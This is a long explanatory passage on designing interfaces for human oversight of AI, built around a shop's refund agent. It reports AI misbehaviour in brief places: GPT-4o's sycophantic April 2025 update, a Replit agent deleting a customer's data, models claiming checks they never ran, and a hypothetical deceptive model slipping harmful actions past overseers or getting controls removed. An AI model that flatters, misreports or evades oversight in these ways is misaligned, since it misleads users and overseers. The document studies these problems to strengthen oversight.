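Raters can also use a different standard from the one the training method assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. People watched two short stretches of driving and chose the better one.

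Suppose one vehicle drives three squares away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2 points, while another drives three squares towards the goal, for −3. The first vehicle now needs six more moves than the second to reach the goal, so it will finish five points behind even with its coin. Someone comparing the two will prefer the first if they judge by points so far, but the second if they judge by the quality of the decisions.

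Training methods often assume that if one option is better by *d* points, a person will choose it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

If people judge by the points earned so far, *d* is 1 and they should choose the first vehicle about 73% of the time. If they judge by the quality of the decisions, *d* is −5 and they should choose it less than 1% of the time. A training method based on the wrong standard will therefore produce a wrong estimate of what the person wants.

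The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the rating screen. In one experiment, with 124 people after exclusions, some saw the points each vehicle had collected, some saw how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, and some saw neither. Nobody told them to use the figures, but those who saw one made choices that fitted it more closely. At almost every data set size, training that assumed people chose by the measure they saw produced near-optimal driving at least as often as training on the choices of people who saw neither.

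A real rating screen could not display such figures, because calculating them requires knowing what the person wants, which is what the training is meant to determine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore also tried teaching people one of the standards and, separately, changing only the wording of the question. Both could shift people's choices, but the results were less consistent. When people learned to judge by points so far, their choices followed that standard more closely, but the system trained on those choices drove comparatively poorly.

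A grid with coins is very different from a chatbot, and most chatbot ratings concern one answer at a time instead of a series of decisions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science" because researchers have not studied the effects of subtle changes well. For the refund agent, asking the same raters "Which decision follows the shop's rules?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?" could produce a different model. The team would have to choose the question before collecting the ratings.

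### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had this kind of problem with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

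For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal, one of the scores that training tries to raise. In an early assessment, the company said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A person can click thumbs-up on advice to quit their job long before they know whether it was good.

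The update also changed the use of memory and newer data, which could also have contributed, and OpenAI did not report testing the thumbs ratings by themselves. Its account is good evidence that its staff considered the ratings part of the cause, but it doesn't show how large a part.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings used in training, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery would tend to do well on that measure.

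Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. A late correction can therefore be fast when a company has kept an earlier version that works. The rating buttons would also be easy to change, for example to ask separately whether an answer was pleasant and whether it was accurate, but the ratings already collected would not include those answers.

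OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing.

### The case for deciding early

Designers who join a project after training can still change the wording, layout and defaults, but they have missed the decisions about what data and ratings to collect. In *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?* (2023), many user-experience (UX) designers said they normally joined a project when asked to put an interface on a finished model. For the study, they worked on an early version of a product instead. One suggested training the model on foods from as many cultures as possible. Many wanted users to be able to confirm or correct its outputs. Both are much easier to act on before training.

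*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) reports a similar complaint from a designer whose UX team had no part in labelling the training data, even though the labels would affect what users experienced. But the same study found that when designers specified an interface early and in great detail without the AI engineers, the engineers had trouble building it. Early design seems to work only if both groups take part, but another participant said UX staff were sometimes too busy to join when engineers invited them.

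Limited time and money are another reason to begin early. Bass and John argue that a team that leaves usability to a final round of corrections will run out of time or budget before making them all. They listed 26 situations, including cancelling and undoing, in which a user's need affects the basic structure of the software. They applied the list to a financial system, an information system for drivers and a tool for meetings. Each time, they found problems that they believe would otherwise have stayed hidden until at least the first working version. They did not compare the results with those of teams that worked without the list, and they give no figures for the cost of late changes.

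### The case for deciding late

A designer who starts before training has to guess what the model will do badly. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, cite earlier research that attributed the difficulty of designing for AI to uncertainty about what the system will be able to do and the huge range of outputs it can produce. Their example is a designer at a coffee shop who can't tell whether an ordering agent should ask questions often, report only at the end, or do something in between.

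The refund team might put the order date in large type at the top of the screen because it expects its agent to misread dates. If the finished model reads dates well but accepts photos of the wrong product, the screen will draw the manager's attention away from the photos.

Even an interface that fits the model at launch may soon be out of date. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A company that spent nine months perfecting a review screen for one version might not finish until several updates later.

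#### The Model Mastery Lifecycle

The best division of work between the person and the AI may also change as the AI improves. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes four stages that an AI system may pass through on a given task. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Stage | Person and AI | Possible interface for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The person is clearly in charge | The manager approves every refund |
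| Interaction | They work as partners | The agent pays clear cases and brings her the doubtful ones |
| Zone of uncertainty | It is unclear which of them does better | Staff and agent hand cases to each other, and the screen shows how each has done on similar ones |
| Autonomy | The AI works mostly by itself | The manager checks a daily sample and responds to alerts |

An interface designed for the first stage would work poorly in the last, because a manager who had to approve every refund from a nearly perfect agent would soon stop reading the requests. The agent may also be at different stages for different types of case. It might be ready to handle lost parcels on its own but not damaged goods, so the team would want to set the amount of oversight for each type.

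The zone of uncertainty can last a long time. Suppose staff get 4% of refund decisions wrong and the agent gets 3% wrong. In samples of 200 decisions each, staff would make about eight errors and the agent about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the shop would need to check about 5,300 decisions from each, and it might replace the model before finishing.

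Chignell and colleagues compare deciding whether to give an AI autonomy to a statistical test, because a company can make either of two mistakes. It can grant autonomy and get worse results, or withhold autonomy from an AI that would have done better. They advise caution about the first mistake but warn that too much caution leads to the second. They also recommend introducing AI gradually, as evidence of its reliability builds up.

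Chignell and colleagues proposed their framework without testing it in an experiment. They treat human ability as roughly constant while the AI improves. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills suggests that people may get worse at a task once they stop doing it, which would make autonomy look better partly because people's skills had declined. A new model can also do worse than the old one on some cases, so the interface may have to return to closer supervision. Chignell and colleagues do not think detailed rules for designing such interfaces are possible yet.

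### Deciding some things early and others late

A team can respond to both arguments by building the log, the pause and a way to reverse actions early, while leaving the layout, prompts and defaults open. The first three are hard to add later and useful whatever mistakes the model makes. The manager will want to stop wrong refunds whether the agent has misread a date or accepted the wrong photo. The best layout depends on which of those mistakes is common, so it makes sense to choose it after seeing the model work.

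A company can sometimes add a protection late. Replit separated development databases from live ones, but only after its agent had deleted a customer's data.

For the refund agent, the early and late decisions are hard to separate completely. The wording of an approval prompt can wait, but the software must be able to hold a payment while the manager decides. A later redesign might list the shop's requirements for a refund and show which ones the agent had checked. That would be easy only if the log had recorded each check separately. The team doesn't know which displays it will want, so it has a reason to log more than the first screen uses. But customers' messages and photos are private, and keeping all of them for years is risky. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the rule, the order details and the result of each check for a long time, and delete the photos once the dispute period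 ends.

The rating screen should also be designed early, because a team can't recover judgements it never asked raters to make. The team can still test the questions on a few dozen cases before paying for thousands of ratings.

If layouts and defaults are left open, the overseer has to learn each new version. If the "pause" button moves every month, the manager may reach for the wrong place in an emergency. The team could keep the emergency controls fixed while it revises the rest of the screen.

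### Testing the interface with a simulated AI

A team can test an interface before it has a working model. In a Wizard of Oz study, a person secretly plays the part of the unfinished system. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study with 20 employees of a large technology company. Each participant typed requests into a chat window, and a researcher in another room carried them out on a website with a mouse and keyboard. The participant watched the cursor move and could press a button to interrupt. The researchers revealed the set-up at the end.

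The participants tried six tasks on either a holiday-rental site or a shopping site. One task began with an ambiguous request, and another went smoothly. In a third, the "agent" got stuck in a loop because the option it was looking for was unavailable. In a fourth, it appeared to work normally but chose the wrong option, which is a silent defect. Of the last two, one involved spending money and the other involved sending someone a message.

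The test showed the researchers where users disagreed before anyone had built an agent. When a request was ambiguous, some participants wanted the agent to make an assumption if little depended on the choice. Others wanted it to ask, and one worried about being led to the wrong product without learning that there was another. A designer could have the agent ask only when the possible results differ enough to matter. However, Cheng and colleagues studied preferences and asked participants to think aloud, so their findings do not show how many errors people would catch with a given design.

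The refund team could adapt the method to measure that. A staff member would play the agent and work through 40 old complaints, paying four refunds that broke the rules. The manager would use a mock-up of the screen, and the team would count how many of the four she stopped and how many good refunds she blocked. With a few managers and a second version of the screen, the team could find serious problems in a week. The test would also show what managers expect "pause" to do, such as whether it should hold refunds the agent has already approved. It could not show whether the finished software would stop.

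The simulation's accuracy depends on how well the team guesses the model's mistakes. A person playing an agent also tends to work more slowly and understand requests better than the real one, so the test may make oversight look easier than it will be. Written rules can at least keep the person's behavior consistent. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), a researcher played a voice assistant for people using engineering design software, typing messages that a computer read aloud. The researcher had guidelines to watch especially for moments when the user hesitated or moved on to a new part of the job.

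Once a model is available, the team can replace the person with it and repeat the test. Liang and colleagues built a tool for this stage, AgentUXlab, that lets designers choose how an agent interacts with users and then run it on a website without writing code. Fourteen people tried it. The study was about what designers need from such a tool, so it does not show whether the interfaces they made would help overseers.

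### What is still unknown about timing

None of these studies compares similar teams that designed the same interface early and late. Bass and John's argument that late changes to a program's structure are expensive is plausible, but they were writing in 2001, when programmers had to make such changes by hand. Coding agents may have made it cheaper to add a log or a pause button, but they can't recover evidence that nobody saved or ratings that nobody collected.

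The two studies of when designers join AI projects are also fairly old, dating from 2022 and 2023, before most companies were building agents. A team that builds on another company's model today may have designers from the first day and still have no influence over how it is trained.

Companies could collect better evidence by recording, for each change they make to their own interfaces after release, how many hours it took, which earlier decision made it difficult, and how many errors overseers caught before and after. Even a few dozen records would help show whether pausing and logging are the hardest features to add late, or whether other decisions create more work.

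## Who should design the interface

In the online shop with the refund agent, the engineers know which payments the software can cancel, the support manager knows what makes a complaint look suspicious, and a designer knows how to arrange the evidence on a screen. They also have different goals. The engineers may be keen to launch the agent, the designer may want people to enjoy using it, and the manager may want to clear the queue by the end of the day. Anyone who designs the interface alone is likely to leave out what the others know and favour their own goal.

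### Model engineers and product designers

In ordinary software development, designers find out what users need and write a specification, and engineers build it. This works for a simple to-do list, because the designer can say exactly what happens when someone adds a task. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, the 2022 interview study, explains why it fails for a to-do list that creates tasks from emails. Someone has to decide which emails to train the model on, what counts as a task, and what the screen should do when the model is unsure. Each of these decisions requires knowledge of both the users and the model.

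The researchers interviewed 21 people at 14 organisations: seven software engineers working on AI, six user-experience professionals, and eight managers, data scientists and research scientists. They found that engineers had reasons to explore new capabilities without considering what users needed. One manager, whose product had to analyse and label videos, said engineers would "get obsessed with trying to identify guns", which hardly mattered for the product.

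In another case, an AI team created a detailed set of labels for media content and then asked a designer to fit them into a voice assistant. The labels meant little to users and did not match the categories already on the screen. Fixing them took extensive rework, including feedback to retrain the model. The manager overseeing the refund agent could have the same trouble if its engineers labelled cases "policy class 4" when the manager thinks in terms of broken goods and lost parcels.

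Designers know more about how people will read such a label, but they may misjudge the model. One research scientist said that some designers don't let an algorithm make even suggestions it could make well, while others expect it to always work. A manager said designers needed to understand failure cases and confidence scores, because a user's path through an AI product depends on a series of uncertain predictions. If a designer draws only the path where everything goes right, the overseer will have no screen for the cases where something goes wrong.

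Product teams can also reward designers for the wrong result. A data scientist in the study pointed out that counting how many items people interact with can make one version look more successful than another even when users disagree. A company that judged approval screens by completed reviews per hour would favour a design that encourages people to click quickly.

#### Sharing unfinished work

Teams in the study got around these problems by showing each other details that a finished specification would hide, which the researchers call "leaky abstractions". Designers shared raw user data and rough storyboards. Engineers shared spreadsheets of the model's rules or wrote notes on drawings of the screen to explain what the software was doing.

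One designer, for example, asked for a system that recognised ten facial expressions. Tests of an early version showed that three of them were too hard to recognise reliably, but that two the designer had not requested worked well. The designer could then choose from the expressions the model could recognise reliably. If the engineers had received the list as a final specification, they might have spent months on the three difficult expressions or delivered a product that often got them wrong.

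The researchers conclude that teams should delay writing a full specification and keep revising the model and the interface together. For an agent, this advice suits labels, explanations and layout better than the log or the pause control, which are hard to add later.

The study is good evidence that handing over finished specifications causes trouble, since people in different jobs described both sides of the problem. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, because the researchers recruited participants through university and industry contacts and by referral, relied on their accounts of which collaborations had worked, and did not measure whether the resulting interfaces helped anyone catch errors.

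Later tools, such as Liang and colleagues' AgentUXlab, let designers learn about a model more directly. A designer could use one to see how the refund agent behaves when a photo is missing, but may still need an engineer to change that behaviour.

### Human-factors specialists and safety researchers

Human-factors specialists know how attention fails and how to test whether a display works. In the nuclear and medical fields, companies need this knowledge to get regulators to approve their products. At an AI company without such a regulator, specialists may only be able to give advice, which a manager facing a launch date may ignore.

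A specialist working alone may design a clear display of the wrong information. In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, a computer scientist who signs as Jessica discussed what research on human-computer interaction could contribute to AI alignment. The discussion below the post describes a display for global health experts who work with data on disease outbreaks. The researchers who built it expected to show statistical uncertainty, but found that the larger uncertainty came from differences in data quality between places, which the experts accounted for only in their heads. Better charts of the statistical uncertainty would not have shown these differences.

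Safety researchers know of model failures that designers and customers are unlikely to anticipate. They may have seen a model report a check it never ran, or lose an instruction when the system shortened a long conversation. They can use these cases to decide which information the interface must take from the log rather than the model, and which errors to plant in a test.

Machine-learning researchers may have little reason to study the people who use an interface. Jessica argues that the average researcher in the field who is interested in alignment gains little from adopting methods from human-computer interaction. Collaboration between fields is slow and messy, while AI research moves quickly. Jessica adds that people who study users have to learn enough machine learning to make concrete suggestions, because machine-learning researchers aren't obliged to listen to them.

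A safety researcher who designed the refund interface alone might require approval for every refund above $10. The manager could then stop more bad refunds, but she would also get so many prompts that she might stop reading them.

### The professionals who will do the overseeing

The future overseers know the work best and will have to use the interface. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with experience of marking student work to design an interface for overseeing an AI that did the marking for them. They worked in groups of three, with two groups from computer science and two from psychology, and each group met for two two-hour sessions.

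The participants began by overseeing the AI on paper. They had 20 minutes to check its marks for 82 answers against a sample solution. They then wrote down what they had tried and how it felt, and together sorted their needs into themes. In the second session, they proposed solutions and built a paper model of their ideal interface.

Most participants started by re-marking every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they could not finish, and many found the work frustrating. One said the layout had made them return to "old habits of grading exams". The participants then considered checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, unusual ones, and those of students who had narrowly failed.

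Faas and colleagues sorted the participants' requests into four groups:

- **A clear role.** Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it encouraged people to mark everything again. They included only a button to finish the whole task.
- **An understanding of the AI.** Participants wanted confidence scores, explanations, and highlighting of the parts of an answer that had determined the mark.
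- **Meaningful work.** Some wanted to concentrate on borderline cases or add helpful comments for students.
- **Contact with others.** One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Another added a penguin that danced when a student's answer was good.

An engineer could easily overlook some of the problems these ideas address. For example, an accept button suggested to an experienced marker that the job was to approve every mark. Boredom is another problem, because bored people are less likely to look closely. Faas and colleagues therefore combined the workshop results with a psychological model of job design to produce 12 considerations for designers, including variety in the cases people review and feedback on what their corrections achieved.

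#### Why wishes are not enough

An overseer's own goals can differ from the purpose of the oversight. One participant looked mainly for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, and said that too many points did not hurt a student. Another felt bad about taking points away. An interface built around those wishes would first show the students who had narrowly failed. This would help those who deserved to pass, but it would not help the overseer find students who had passed by mistake, which could matter a lot in a medical exam.

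Removing the accept button also has a drawback. If the interface records only that someone finished the task, the university can't tell which answers that person read. The interface could record which answers the person opened, without asking for a decision on each, but opening an answer does not prove that they checked it.

Other requests could make people trust the AI too much. Several participants wanted to talk to it as a colleague, and two groups gave it a human or animal character. Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias and over-reliance. The participants also asked for explanations. In some of the earlier experiments, people liked having explanations but accepted more wrong answers because of them.

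The participants had overseen the AI for only 20 minutes and had almost no experience of using AI for marking. Half of them were students in their early twenties. After six months in the job, they might care less about the penguin and more about how long each page takes to load. Faas and colleagues did not test the designs, so nobody knows whether they would help people find wrong marks. A follow-up study could plant ten wrong marks among the 82 answers and compare the participants' design with a plain list.

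### The organisations that deploy the system

An employer decides how many cases each overseer reviews, what training they get, and what happens to someone who stops the system unnecessarily. It knows these conditions better than the software's developer does. But it often buys AI to save money, so it has a reason to keep reviews short.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out what an overseer needs in order to notice a problem and act on it. The following table applies their framework to the refund shop. (The failures and the last column are illustrations, not taken from the framework.)

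| What the overseer needs | How it could fail in the shop | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Available information | The log doesn't keep the customer's photo | Engineers |
| Information she can notice | The photo is three clicks away | Designers and human-factors specialists |
| Information she can interpret | She doesn't know that the agent often misjudges photos | Engineers and trainers |
| Authority | She can report a refund but not stop it | The shop's managers |
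| Skills | Nobody has taught her the refund rules | The shop's managers |
| Willingness to act | Her bonus depends on refunds cleared per hour | The shop's managers |
| Awareness of the situation | The screen doesn't show that 60 refunds are waiting | Designers and engineers |
| Coordination | Two managers each assume the other is checking | The shop's managers |
| A workable intervention | Cancelling one refund takes ten minutes | Engineers |

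A software supplier could provide a perfect screen and still leave four of these problems unsolved. But the shop also depends on the supplier, because even excellent staff with plenty of time couldn't examine a photo that the software had thrown away. EU law therefore places duties on both the provider and the deployer of high-risk systems.

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also cite research on organisations that blamed an individual overseer for failures that began with the design. A shop that designed the interface alone might be tempted to protect itself more than its customers by adding a box reading "I have checked this refund", allowing ten seconds for the check, and holding the manager responsible for whatever went wrong.

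The framework comes with a template that developers, employers and auditors can fill in together. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. This suggests that filling in the template can expose gaps in oversight, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

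An organisation that both builds and uses a system can fix more of these problems itself. Duolingo could plant false cheating alerts in its supervisors' normal work and then rewrite their guidelines, because it controlled the detector, the screen and the job. A shop that rents its agent would need the supplier's agreement to plant a bad refund, or a way to plant one in a copy of the system.

### Users and other non-experts

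Users know what they want and which losses they can accept. Someone with a backup may reasonably let an agent delete files that another person would want to protect. But users usually want to finish a task, and they may change a setting to get rid of an interruption, as many Claude Code users did. In Yan's experiment, writing their own rules beforehand did not help participants block more unwanted actions.

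Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Keep It Safe*, studied whether non-experts could set limits for an AI system if the interface helped them. The system was meant to choose hints for children playing Riddle Books, a game about mathematical word problems. Education experts had written about 100 hints, each for a particular situation in which a child was stuck. The researchers wanted to know which of the game's roughly 540 situations each hint would also suit. There were up to 54,000 combinations, more than the experts had time to judge.

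Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, used a child's diagram to judge whether a hint was safe to show. An unsafe hint might tell the child something false. The main measure was precision, the share of "yes" answers that were correct. It was only 27% in the first experiment, and a longer tutorial did not improve it.

The researchers then required workers to write a reason of at least eight words for each "yes" answer, but not for "no" answers. Precision was 87% with this requirement and 30% without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the 87% comes from only 15 answers by nine workers. In a repeat with 11 answers, precision was 73%, compared with 45% when workers had to explain both "yes" and "no", but that difference could have been due to chance.

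Asking for a reason only when someone permits an action makes refusal the easier choice. In the repeat experiment, workers said "yes" to about 10% of cases when only "yes" needed a reason, and to 33% when both answers did. An approval prompt could likewise ask for a reason only when someone permits one of a few dangerous actions. But Mandel and colleagues checked only the "yes" answers, so they could not tell how many good hints the workers had rejected, which would be the equivalent of refusing an agent's harmless actions.

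#### Writing rules instead of judging cases

The researchers also built an interface in which workers wrote a rule for each hint by choosing from menus, such as showing it only when the child's diagram had a certain feature. Workers could see examples of the situations their rule included and excluded. For almost the same total pay, about $109, the rules produced 1,246 permissions, compared with 269 from judging cases one at a time. Precision was also higher, at 41% compared with 24%.

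However, if those percentages hold for all the permissions, the rules allowed about 735 unsuitable hints and 510 suitable ones, compared with about 204 and 65 for the individual judgements. A single mistaken rule can permit hundreds of actions, just as a careless click on "Always Allow" can. The interface made non-experts more productive, but an expert would still have to check their rules before children saw the hints.

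The accuracy figures depend on the judgement of the first author, who decided which permissions were correct without knowing which design had produced them. Mandel and colleagues also suspected that automated accounts had lowered the quality of the answers in the last experiment. Users who set limits for their own agent have more reason to be careful than someone paid a few dollars to answer a batch of questions.

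The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, recommends that designers assume people will make mistakes and use systems in unintended ways. Safety should therefore not depend on people using the system as intended. For the refund agent, the interface could let the manager choose the order of cases and lower the limit above which she must approve a payment, but not let her turn off the log or raise that limit without a colleague's agreement.

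### Interface design and unsafe models

Some contributors to LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk, consider interface design a neglected part of alignment. They argue that a well-trained model can still lead to bad results if its interface encourages people to stop thinking about what they are accepting. In *What are important UI-shaped problems that Lightcone could tackle?* (April 2025), Raemon asked readers which interface problems Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum, should work on.

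The main objection came from a commenter on Jessica's post, who wrote that a typical alignment researcher sees the interface as one of many places where an advanced AI system could fail, and usually not the most worrying one. If the system has developed a goal that conflicts with what people want and is clever enough to manipulate them, it is unclear how a better interface would help. The commenter still thought work on interfaces could be valuable.

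For ordinary mistakes, improving the interface can help as much as improving the model. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and the overseer catches half of the harmful ones, so ten get through. Halving the number of harmful actions would reduce this to five, and so would raising the overseer's hit rate from 50% to 75%. A company could reasonably choose whichever was cheaper.

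The calculation assumes that the hit rate stays the same whatever the model does. A model that deceives its overseer would lower the hit rate by choosing harmful actions that look normal on the screen. If the rate fell to 5%, 19 of the 20 actions would get through. The objection is therefore strongest against displays that rely on the model's own account of its work. It is weaker against controls that software outside the model enforces, such as an email account that doesn't permit deletion, though a sufficiently capable model might still get around such a control or persuade someone to remove it.

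The two kinds of work also overlap, because the screen on which people rate answers helps determine what a model learns. A poor screen can make the model less safe before any overseer sees it. Jessica's reply to the objection was that research on human-computer interaction covers much more than the final screen and tries to bring users' needs into every stage of development. The post argues that the field may be most valuable for getting researchers to reconsider their objective, much as a statistician might tell a client to collect different data instead of offering a cleverer analysis.

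Sometimes no interface would be good enough, and a designer whose job is to improve the interface may have no authority to say so. The discussion under the post mentions research arguing that some uses of prediction, such as deciding whom to hire or release from custody, were a bad idea from the start and that a better interface can't fix them.

### Dividing the authority

Companies can divide decisions about an oversight interface in several ways. The simplest is to let a product manager decide, with advice from everyone else. This is fast and makes one person clearly responsible. But the manager can overrule a warning when a launch is near, much as OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts.

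A joint team would give each group the decisions it knows most about. In the shop, the support manager could decide what evidence she needs, the engineers how to record it, and the designer how to present it. They would share drafts, as the teams in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* did, so that nobody promised something the others couldn't deliver. But everyone on the team may want to launch, and a shared decision can leave nobody responsible for the result, as in the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues examined.

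A company can give a tester from outside the team the power to block a release. The NRC has this role for nuclear control rooms, but a company could also create it internally, provided the tester did not report to the person responsible for the launch date. The tester would plant errors in realistic work and require overseers to catch a minimum share of them without rejecting too many correct outputs.

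#### Why the tester should be independent

Suppose ten support workers each review a batch of refunds containing four planted errors, and the interface passes if they catch at least 24 of the 40. If each error has an independent chance of being caught, an interface with a true hit rate of 70% would pass about 94% of the time, and one with a true hit rate of 50% would pass about 13% of the time. This test is reasonable if the team runs it only once.

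If the team can keep repeating the test, the weaker interface has a 51% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if nothing about it improves. The company would then report the pass and might honestly believe it. An independent tester can set the pass mark beforehand, keep the planted errors secret, record every attempt, and require a real change to the design before each new attempt.

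An independent tester who is blamed for accidents but not for delays may block too much. The team may also learn to design for the test, for example by highlighting the kinds of error that the tester usually plants. Changing the errors each time would make this harder, and safety researchers and experienced overseers could suggest new ones. The company could also publish the tester's reasons internally, so that a senior manager who overruled the tester would have to do so openly.

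A full test before every release would be excessive for an assistant that suggests recipes. It makes more sense for systems whose errors are serious or hard to reverse, and for changes that could affect whether people catch errors. Moving a menu might need no approval, while a new model behind the same screen might need a new test. The tester should decide which changes need testing, since the product team has an interest in calling changes minor.

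A pass would apply only to the conditions tested. If support workers had two minutes to review each refund during the test and the shop later gave them 20 seconds, the result would no longer apply. The tester could state the maximum workload as a condition of release, and the software could record how long reviews take. The shop's managers would still decide how many people to hire, but they couldn't reduce the time for reviews without anyone noticing.
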